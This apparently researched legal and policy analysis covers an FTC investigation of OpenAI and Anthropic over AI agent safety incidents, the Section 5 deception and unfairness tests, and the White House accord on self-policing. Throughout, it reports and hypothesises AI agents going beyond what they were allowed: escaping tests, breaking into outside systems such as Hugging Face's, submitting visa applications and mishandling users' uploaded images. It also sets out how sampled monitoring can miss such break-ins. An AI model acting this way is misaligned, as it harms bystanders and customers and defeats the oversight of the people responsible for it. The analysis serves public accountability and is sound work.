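The request about security incidents may be the hardest to satisfy. Walker recounts an Axios report, published shortly before the investigation became public, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents, including some that had not yet been disclosed. Many may turn out to be trivial or false alarms. But a demand for every document about each of them would cover an enormous amount of material, and the companies' lawyers have probably asked for a narrower definition of "incident". The FTC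 has good reason to resist too narrow a definition, because it can't learn about undisclosed incidents from the companies' websites. Deutscher reports that the agency is expanding its technology staff to support the investigation. It will need the additional staff to review the companies' answers.

Some of the documents could help the companies. Walker reports that on 28 September OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then its latest model, because it did poorly in safety tests. Internal records of this decision might show that the company's safeguards sometimes work, but they might equally show what OpenAI knew about earlier models that it did release.

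Neither description of the demands mentions children, which is a little surprising given Ferguson's public statements and a September Wall Street Journal report that the FTC planned to investigate how ChatGPT and other chatbots affect children's mental health. The omission makes it less likely that worries about children started this investigation, although "consumer protection" and "product safety" are broad enough to include them. The FTC may also be handling that subject separately.

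### The companies' replies

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". OpenAI promises very little by this, because a company can engage constructively and still bargain over every request, and the rules require it to meet the staff anyway.

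Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the reports. Securities law restricts what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, which may explain this, but Anthropic kept publishing accounts of its safety incidents during the same month. Its fullest known response is the S-1. Companies must warn investors about important legal risks in that filing, so describing the demand there is neither an admission nor a protest. The demand was one of many items in the section on risks, which Almazora, citing Reuters, puts at about 94 pages.

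House Democrats had pressed both companies for answers about their agents in August, Constantin reports. Unlike a letter from members of the minority party, the FTC's demand compels a reply.

### Testimony and later steps

Within two weeks, the FTC moved on to demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. It sent the demands on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The spokesperson who confirmed this to Curi did not name the executives. Curi's source had said earlier in the month that the agency planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products.

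The FTC probably sent these demands before it had read many of the documents, because under the standard time limits the companies still had more than a week to object to the first demands. Investigators usually want documents before they question a senior witness, since an executive can easily answer "I don't recall" when investigators have no email to show. The hearings may therefore have come weeks or months later. Sending the demands early gives busy executives notice and puts pressure on the company.

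No later step had been reported by early December 2026. No outlet had named a new corporate recipient or reported that any executive had testified, that METR had responded to the news that the FTC wanted information from it, or that Anthropic or OpenAI had filed a petition to quash. Such a petition would normally be public, so both companies are most likely complying or negotiating, perhaps with extended deadlines.

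The silence is much weaker evidence about the rest. The FTC takes testimony in private and does not have to announce whom it has questioned or sent demands to. Anthropic disclosed its demand because it was about to sell shares to the public. METR has no shareholders to inform, so it could have received a demand in November that only it and the FTC know about.

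## What would the FTC have to prove?

To win a case under Section 5, the FTC would have to prove that a company either misled consumers about something that mattered to them or injured them unfairly. It can accuse a company of both. Deception is usually easier to prove because the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A case about what a lab told its customers could be strong if the lab made specific promises and its records contradict them. A case about an agent that broke into another company's computers would be weaker, mainly because the law protects consumers and the obvious victim is a business.

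Either case would be civil. The FTC would have to show that its account is more likely than not true, but it wouldn't have to show that the company meant harm.

### The deception test

Congress did not define deception in Section 5. The current test comes from a letter to a House committee in which the FTC (1983) drew three requirements from its past cases.

The FTC would have to prove that the company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead. A used-car dealer who turns back an odometer misleads buyers about the mileage. Keeping quiet about a cracked engine is also misleading, because offering a car for sale implies that it runs. The FTC does not have to find a buyer who believed the dealer. In a note to the letter, the FTC added that advertising is also deceptive when the seller has no reasonable basis for it. A dealer who has never measured a car's fuel consumption can't advertise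 50 miles to the gallon and hope the figure is right.

The claim must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The FTC's example of an unreasonable belief is that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and a baker isn't responsible for that mistake. But if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The agency judges an advertisement aimed at children by how an ordinary child would understand it, and one aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

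Finally, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. A claim about a car's mileage, for example, is material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about safety, cost or how well a product works. It usually ignores boasts that nobody takes seriously, although it did object when a company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", among other gross exaggerations.

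The word "safe" falls somewhere between a boast and a factual claim. In 1972 the FTC ruled against the tire maker Firestone, which had advertised "the safe tire", and an appeals court upheld the ruling a year later. About 15 percent of people in a survey took the advertisement to mean that every Firestone tire was completely safe or free of defects. A lab that calls its model safe therefore can't count on a judge to dismiss the word as a boast.

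### Hypothetical case: an agent that exceeds its permissions

In this invented example, a lab sells a $20-a-month AI agent that sorts people's email and files. The lab advertises that the agent "stays within its permissions", and customers choose which folders it may open. In the lab's tests before the launch, the agent opened something without permission in one task out of 500.

The advertisement makes an express claim, so the FTC would not have to argue about what the lab implied. The lab would reply that reasonable customers know all software has faults. That is a fair defense, but its strength depends on the error rate. If the agent breached its permissions in about one task in 500, a customer who gave it ten tasks a day would see a breach about every 50 days, and few people would call that staying within permissions. If the rate were one in ten million, the same customer would wait about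 2,700 years for a breach, and the claim would be true for all practical purposes. For a rate between these extremes, the FTC might need a survey of what customers took the promise to mean.

Materiality would be easy to show because the claim is express and people deciding whether to give software access to their email care what it will open. The FTC could win without proving that any customer lost money or even noticed a breach. It also would not have to prove that the lab knew the claim was false, although the test results would prove that it did.

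The FTC has brought similar cases over false claims about AI products. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In April 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent tests put its accuracy on general text at 53 percent, which is little better than guessing. Like Workado, the hypothetical lab made a claim that the evidence contradicted. If it had skipped the tests, it would have had no evidence for its claim, like DoNotPay.

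Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on whether the FTC was right. Their claims were also easier to check than a promise that an agent will never do something, because nobody can test an agent on every possible task. This difficulty probably hurts the lab more than the FTC, because the seller needs a reasonable basis for the claim.

### Would a published warning protect the lab?

Labs often release a new model with a system card, a long technical report that describes its tests and known faults. If the hypothetical lab had disclosed the one-in-500 rate on page 90 of its system card, the advertisement would probably still be deceptive. In its 1983 letter, the FTC warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and that fine print and routine disclaimers may not be enough. A company can break the law by attracting customers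 with a false claim even if they learn the truth before they buy.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (Third Circuit, 2015) concerned a hotel company that hackers had broken into three times. Wyndham's privacy policy cautioned that "guaranteed security" did not exist, online or off, but it also made specific claims about encryption and firewalls, which the FTC alleged were untrue. A lower court refused to dismiss the deception claim despite the general caution. That is encouraging for the FTC, but the appeals court did not review that part of the decision and the parties later settled, so the case doesn't resolve whether a general caution can defeat such a claim.

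A lab would have a better defence if it put a clear warning next to the claim, such as "in testing, the agent exceeded its permissions in about one task in 500". Selling the agent only to professional programmers could also help, because a court might expect them to read the technical documentation before giving the agent access to anything valuable.

The FTC may have trouble treating the system card itself as deceptive. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) acknowledged that it was addressing only commercial speech, the kind it has authority to regulate. A lab could argue that a safety report is a contribution to science rather than commercial speech. But in 1988 the FTC held that a cigarette company's paid article about a health study could be commercial speech, even though it looked like an opinion piece. A system card that accompanies a product and describes its qualities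 seems at least as commercial. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge an executive's essay on the future of AI.

### The unfairness test

The FTC used its power over unfair practices more freely in the 1970s, when it tried to restrict advertising to children. The agency misused the power in that decade and caused "consternation in Congress", according to a 2003 speech on its website. In December 1980 the commissioners signed a policy statement that made consumer injury the main test, and in 1994 Congress wrote most of it into law as Section 5(n), also cited as 15 U.S.C. 45(n).

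Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the US Code, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC's 1980 statement illustrates all three with a case. The Holland Furnace company's servicemen took apart people's home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The owners suffered a substantial injury because they paid for things they didn't want. The FTC does not count trivial or speculative harm, and hurt feelings are rarely enough. But a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.

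The owners couldn't reasonably avoid the injury because, unlike someone who buys an ugly lamp, they couldn't shop around for a better offer with their furnaces in pieces. The FTC concedes that people could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but it doesn't expect them to go to that expense.

Leaving the furnaces in pieces also benefited no one. Many other practices have both harms and benefits. For example, a shop that provides little technical information about its goods makes them harder to compare, but it may also charge less. The FTC must weigh the harm against such savings and against the burdens its remedy would impose, including any loss of innovation.

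The FTC may also cite established public policy as evidence of unfairness, although Section 5(n) bars it from making policy the main basis of a case. The federal law against hacking would be an obvious policy to cite against a lab whose agent had broken into computers, but the FTC would still have to prove the injury.

### The data-security precedents

Wyndham is the closest precedent for holding a company responsible for a break-in. Hackers entered the company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC's complaint, they obtained payment card details for more than 619,000 consumers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses, an average of about $17 a person. The complaint described readable card numbers in storage, missing firewalls, and a hotel system whose user name and password were both "micros".

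Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. The Third Circuit disagreed, because a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would end up suing supermarkets over banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket with enough peels on its floor to make 619,000 customers fall should hardly be immune from liability. But the court was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed that the FTC's allegations were true, and the case never went to trial.

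LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better in court. A file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients had become available on a file-sharing network after somebody installed the network's software on an office computer. The FTC ordered the laboratory to create a reasonable security program. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, cancelled the order in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, in an opinion by Judge Tjoflat (2018).

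The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, according to the summary in Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission, No. 16-16270 (11th Cir. 2018)* (2018). They didn't decide whether its security was acceptable, though people sometimes cite the ruling as if they had found that it was. Their objection was that the FTC's order was too vague. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes their complaint that the order demanded a complete overhaul but "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished". The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2018) called the opinion "quite narrow" and "far from crippling" for the FTC, and they were right about its effect on security cases. An AI lab could still use the ruling to challenge an order to run agents "safely", which would be vague in the same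 way.

The FTC has also applied the unfairness test to AI. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable precautions, leading staff to confront shoppers the system had wrongly matched to suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid settled. The case gives some support for treating careless use of an AI system as unfair, but the people harmed were in the company's own shops.

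### Hypothetical case: a test that reaches a real company

Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model's hacking skills against a simulated company. Somebody mistakenly leaves the test computer connected to the internet, and the model enters the real systems of a firm that takes bookings for dentists. The firm has never bought anything from the lab. It spends $180,000 finding and repairing the damage. Whether consumers suffered substantial injury depends on what else happened, as the invented outcomes in the table show.

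| Invented outcome | Consumers affected | Their losses | Substantial injury to consumers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters and leaves without opening patients' data | None | $0 | No, unless the booking firm counts as a consumer |
| The agent opens 40 patients' records, which nobody else sees | 40 | No money | Doubtful |
| Bookings fail for two days | 60,000 | $8 each in fares and missed-appointment fees, $480,000 in all | Probably |
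| The agent posts 400,000 card numbers online | 400,000 | One person in 20 loses $60, $1.2 million in all | Almost certainly |

In the last two outcomes, few people would sue over $8 or even $60, which is one reason to have a public agency that can act on the combined losses. Courts have accepted this reasoning. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Orkin, a pest-control company that had raised supposedly fixed annual fees. The increases cost each customer little but brought in more than $7 million from about 200,000 contracts.

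The case of the 40 opened records is harder because the patients lost privacy but no money. In LabMD, the FTC ruled that exposing medical information was a substantial injury in itself. The Eleventh Circuit expressed doubts about this in 2016, when it suspended the order during the appeal, and its final ruling did not settle the question. Fraudulent charges would be much stronger evidence of injury.

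The patients could not reasonably have avoided any of these injuries. They had no dealings with the lab and probably had never heard of the test. The lab might blame the booking firm for weak passwords, but the patients don't choose the firm's passwords.

The lab's best argument on the facts would be that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm. The public is safer if a lab finds out before release whether its model can hack. But the FTC could define the unfair practice narrowly, as running hacking tests on computers connected to the internet, and then ask what the lab would have lost by disconnecting them.

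Suppose proper isolation costs $40,000 and prevents an escape that would cost patients $480,000. If a single test has a 10 percent chance of escape, the expected harm is $48,000, so the isolation is worth its price. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected harm is only $4,800, and the lab appears to have acted reasonably in running the test without it. But labs run many tests, and if the same $40,000 installation would protect 100 of them, the expected harm at 1 percent each totals $480,000, and failing to pay for it is very hard to defend.

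The law does not require exact arithmetic, and nobody knows the real probabilities, but the calculation shows why FTC staff would want to know how many tests a lab ran and how often its agents had tried to escape before.

### Does a business or a bystander count as a consumer?

Section 5(n) requires injury "to consumers" but does not define "consumers." Businesses can count as consumers when they buy something. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois let the FTC treat small firms and nonprofits as consumers in a case about leased telecommunications equipment. DoNotPay also aimed some of its claims at small businesses. A company that pays for an AI agent and loses its database would have a good argument that it is a consumer, at least if it is small.

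The booking firm's position is weaker because it bought nothing. The history of the law also counts against it. The FTC's 1964 test for unfairness covered substantial injury to "consumers (or competitors or other businessmen)", according to a footnote in the FTC's 1980 statement. In 1994, Congress required injury to consumers and did not mention other businesses. A lab's lawyers would surely argue that Congress left them out on purpose.

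Individual bystanders are better protected. Courts have ruled for the FTC in at least two cases where the injured people were not the company's customers. In 2009 an appeals court ruled against Accusearch, a website that had sold people's telephone records without their consent. In 2010 another appeals court upheld a judgment against Neovi, whose website let swindlers print checks on strangers' bank accounts. The 1980 statement also refers to a settlement with Philip Morris, which had distributed free samples of razor blades in a way that could let small children get hold of them. The children had bought nothing, and the FTC acted on the risk that they would cut themselves.

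The FTC would therefore do better to base its case on the harm to the dentists' patients and treat the booking firm's $180,000 as background. In the real break-ins, this approach would help only where agents reached information about people or interrupted a service that people used. The attack on Hugging Face would be a weak unfairness case if no user was harmed.

### Is an unreleased model "in commerce"?

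In 1975, Congress extended Section 5 from practices "in commerce" to practices "in or affecting commerce", which weakens the argument a lab might make that an internal test is research and not commerce. Under the earlier wording, the Supreme Court held in 1941 that the FTC could not use Section 5 against an Illinois candy maker's sales within Illinois. An agent that shuts down a booking service affects commerce even if nobody can buy the model, and the lab is running the test to develop a product for sale.

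The law also covers some harm abroad. A paragraph that Congress added in 2006 applies Section 5 to practices in foreign commerce if important conduct takes place in the United States, and it allows the FTC to seek compensation for foreign victims. This could matter for the breach of Australia's Medicare portal if OpenAI was running the agent from the United States. The paragraph expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress extends it.

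A more serious objection is that unfairness law developed around how companies treat buyers. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said that most of its unfairness cases aim to stop "some form of seller behavior" that prevents consumers from choosing freely. A botched laboratory test has nothing to do with anyone's choice of product. Section 5(n) contains no such limit, so the FTC could still win. But it would be asking a judge to go further than Wyndham, where the victims were customers who had booked hotel rooms.

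Ferguson's public position may not help much here either. Curi reports that he has echoed others in the administration who believe companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, but in an internal test, the lab hasn't released anything.

### What counts as reasonable safeguards?

No agreed standard exists for keeping an AI agent inside a test, so the labs would probably argue that the FTC was punishing them under an unwritten rule. Wyndham made the same argument about cybersecurity, and the Third Circuit rejected it. The court held that a company has fair notice if it can foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair, even if the rule doesn't settle every close case. It considered the cost-benefit test in Section 5(n) clear enough, particularly for a company that had suffered three attacks.

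The court also noted that the FTC was accusing Wyndham of having no firewalls at critical points, not of having weak ones. A lab that left its tests connected to the internet without checking would look similar. A lab that built and tested a barrier before a model found an unknown flaw in it would have a much better defence.

Wyndham had more official guidance than the labs do. According to JD Supra's *Third Circuit not hospitable to Wyndham*, the court pointed to the FTC's 2007 guidebook on data security and the agency's earlier complaints against other companies. The labs have no equally settled guidance on containing agents. Old settlements can't substitute for such guidance by themselves, because the FTC can't prove unfairness just by showing that a company did less than other companies had agreed to do, according to another commentary on JD Supra.

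The FTC could instead use the ordinary law of negligence, which requires reasonable care. *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the passage in LabMD where the Eleventh Circuit identified negligence as the real source of the FTC's standard. Negligence law can apply to a new technology without an official rule for it. A judge would ask what the lab knew, what other labs were doing and how difficult a better precaution would have been.

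On this approach, timing matters a great deal. Before July 2026, a lab could plausibly say it hadn't expected an agent to leave a test and attack strangers. After the Hugging Face attack, no lab could. OpenAI would have trouble making that claim even about the earlier period, because it has admitted to missing warning signs. The labs' own predictions could also count against them. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that, within six to 12 months, AI might lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet. A company whose chief executive issues such warnings can't easily argue that a smaller break-in was unforeseeable.

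The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* weakens an argument on each side. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the FTC can't expect a judge to adopt its view of what "consumers" means. The Third Circuit had suggested that companies deserve clearer notice when judges defer to an agency than when judges interpret the law themselves, so the labs' complaint about missing rules is also weaker now that judges defer less.

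### How strong a case could the FTC bring?

The FTC's main advantage is the quality of the evidence. Labs keep detailed logs of what their agents do, and both named companies have published accounts of what went wrong. In an ordinary data-security case, investigators may have to reconstruct a breach from incomplete records. Here the companies have already admitted most of the events, so the argument would be about what they had promised and how careful they had been. State attorneys general seem to think a similar theory can win, since their October lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

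Very few consumers are known to have lost anything measurable. Most of the break-ins happened in tests of models that nobody could buy, so they don't contradict an advertisement for a product unless the lab had also made promises about its testing. The labs have published many warnings about their models. They could also argue that agents are useful to millions of people and that rules against every mishap would slow safety research. Finally, they could say that the subject belongs to another agency. The FTC said in its 1980 statement that it had once refused to require fuller labels on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying the propellants. Deferring to other bodies is only a policy, however, and a court would be unlikely to dismiss a case because of it.

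An unfairness case over the break-ins alone looks weak. The FTC would be asking a court to accept a business as a consumer or count slight harm to individuals as substantial, and to treat an internal test as an unfair trade practice. It could win on each point, but it would probably have to win on all of them. The case would be much stronger if the documents showed an incident in which many members of the public lost money or a service they relied on.

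The ChatGPT images are a more promising basis for a case because the people affected were OpenAI's customers, and what a company will do with people's pictures is plainly material. The outcome would depend on what OpenAI's privacy policy said and what users saw when they uploaded the pictures. The FTC would have a weak case if OpenAI had clearly told users that agents with internet access might handle their uploads. But if OpenAI had specifically promised to keep the pictures within the company and a few trusted suppliers, the FTC could point to at least 53 occasions on which OpenAI's agents broke that promise.

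## What did the companies promise in the White House accord?

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to monitor their AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make a committee of the board responsible for getting problems fixed. The promises are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. They also leave out most of what an auditor would need to know, such as what standard to apply. On 3 December the companies agreed on their first deadlines, which fall at the end of December and the end of January.

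### The document and its signatories

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, though the term usually means AI far beyond human ability. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

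President Trump signed the accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Later lists of the companies name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

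House Speaker Mike Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, were among those who attended the White House lunch without signing, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also met Trump that day. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, although both develop their own AI models.

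After the lunch, Trump also said the executives would help communities that host data centers, by giving money to local schools or reducing energy costs. That promise is not part of the accord.

### Internal controls

Each company first promises to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, both during training and after release. The companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects this wording with the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

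In practice, a company would need to test a model repeatedly during training, for instance to see whether it could help someone make a pathogen. To prevent break-ins, the company would have to isolate its test computers from the internet, record what its agents do and have a quick way to stop them. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. In July 2023, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts.

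The accord sets no level of ability at which a company must delay or withhold a model. If a company found that its model could help design a chemical weapon, that discovery would fulfill its promise to monitor. The company would then have to fix the problem, but it could decide what counted as a fix.

### An internal team to check the controls

The second promise requires each company to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone deals with any problems. The Associated Press left this promise out of its summary, perhaps because it sounds so much like the first. People who run a control are poorly placed to judge it, so banks and other large companies often separate the two jobs. At an AI lab, one group of engineers might build a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour by agents. A separate team would then stage break-ins to test whether the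 monitor flagged them and whether anyone responded.

The teams' authority will matter more than their skill. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If so, OpenAI had staff who saw the danger but lacked the power to make the company act. The word "empower" suggests that the new teams should have that power, but the accord does not specify whether a team can stop a test or a release, or whom it can turn to if managers overrule it.

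### An outside auditor

The third promise is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are working. The accord does not define who qualifies, so an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company and a research group such as METR could all apply, although they do very different work. There is no licence, no list of approved auditors and no rule about who pays, so a company can choose its own auditor and presumably will pay it too. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow published standards, and investors can read their opinions.

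In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. The objection is sound, though Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules about auditors' qualifications. The accounting firm EY, which also has a commercial interest in the subject, published advice for directors in November in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

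The standard the auditor applies is an even bigger problem than the auditor's qualifications. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than assessing whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a week, and its control is to review a random 1 percent of them. If staff reviewed 10,000 tasks, the auditor would find that the control is operating as intended. But if 20 of the million tasks involved break-ins, the review would miss all 20 about four times out of five. The accord doesn't require the auditor to point this out, though a conscientious one would.

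The companies also don't have to publish the auditors' reports, which go to the board. This is odd because the stated purpose of the four steps is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and people who can't read a report have to rely on the company's description of it.

### A committee of the board

Finally, each company must designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee receives reports from the internal team, the outside auditor and the staff who run the controls, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. To do this properly, the directors would have to question the auditor without managers present and check later whether the fixes worked.

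The accord doesn't define "independent" here either. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can in effect choose the directors who will oversee its safety. Still, this may turn out to be the most useful of the four promises. Directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they weren't told, which gives them a personal reason to act on it.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices as models improve. They could use these meetings to settle some of the missing definitions.

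### Legal force

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Ignoring the accord would not itself break any law, although the FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

Johnson called the accord a "statement of principles" and described the commitments as voluntary, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and, in the Reuters report, "almost like a constitution". Johnson's description is more accurate, and the comparison to a constitution is misleading because courts enforce constitutions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project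 optimism and police yourselves."

The signatories promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. They also agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the accord's text. They did not promise to support such a law.

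### The Senate bill

Congress was not close to passing a law at the time. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. After the lunch, Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because the technology had changed, and that consensus was "elusive".

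Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The bill would reportedly have made safety reviews mandatory, and the objection reportedly came on the day of the accord's signing. One senator's objection can stop a bill only when its sponsor asks to pass it by unanimous consent, which the Senate normally uses for uncontroversial measures. The objection is therefore little evidence of how a majority would have voted on AI safety, but it left the accord without legal backing for the time being.

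### What the signatories and critics said

The signatories differed in their enthusiasm for the accord. Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more reserved, saying that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

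Under the text of the accord, each company's own staff, directors and chosen auditor do the checking, and no company has a right to inspect another. This doesn't match how Musk and Trump described the arrangement. Musk said the companies would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than having them grade only their own, and Trump said they would be "policing each other".

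Critics mainly objected to relying on the companies at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that incidents like the recent break-ins would have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

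Trump replied that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, but the accord depends on outside auditors doing so. He also argued that the companies would behave because their businesses are at stake "if something goes wrong". Customers may indeed leave a lab they don't trust, but the labs had the same incentive before July 2026 and the break-ins still happened.

Zuckerberg had a better answer, that the accord was a start the whole industry could agree on and that the companies might do more later. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, also saw it as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves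 questions about governance unanswered.

The best evidence for self-policing is that OpenAI decided, the day before the signing, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, though no law required it to. But OpenAI had missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, so its record supports Jia's position at least as well as Trump's. The quality of a company's decisions can change from month to month, and under the accord outsiders may hear only about the good ones.

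### Who oversees the accord?

Trump suggested on 29 September that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also promised to name someone within days to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

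Clayton appears to be the promised overseer, because his task force later negotiated the accord's deadlines with the companies. Trump had apparently not appointed a separate committee of ten by early December, and the task force has probably taken its place. One of the task force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating two of the signatories.

A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The incident prompted the task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By 15 October, the task force had formally adopted a charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). But it can't penalize a company for breaking the accord, because the accord contains no penalties.

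### What the companies have done since

The main progress since the signing is a timetable, which came about nine weeks later. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the dates that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Promise in the accord |
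|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the board's independent committee meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | Board committee |

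The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has acted, but they are still voluntary. The date for the board committee is especially loose, since each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Auditors may start work a month before the companies finish the standards for the controls being audited. The board committees may then hold their first reviews before any auditor has reported, because the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company may be free to write its own standards, since they are "internal".

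Some of the wording is also still unsettled. The controls must monitor models in "critical areas", but the companies and the White House have not fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor's account of the meeting. The White House also described the aim as keeping models from entering systems in "unexpected" ways, while the accord uses "unintended". The difference may be accidental, but an auditor would need to know which word to apply, because after a summer of break-ins a lab could reasonably expect its agents to attempt another without intending it.

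## Does the investigation conflict with the administration's reliance on self-policing?

The investigation and the accord conflict less than their timing suggests. The accord doesn't promise the companies any protection from existing laws, and President Trump has said that the government can use those laws against AI companies that cause harm. The FTC might even be able to treat a broken promise in the accord as deceptive, though it would have a much better case if the company had repeated the promise to its customers. The administration moved further from self-policing on 9 October 2026, when its new task force told AI companies to report and fix incidents at once. Officials called this "not optional" but cited no law requiring it.

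### The case for a contradiction

On 29 September Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and the FTC confirmed its investigation the next day. Raw Story and Ruberry both set the two events side by side. Basu wrote that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the series of AI safety failures. If self-regulation were the whole response, an agency compelling companies to hand over documents would contradict it.

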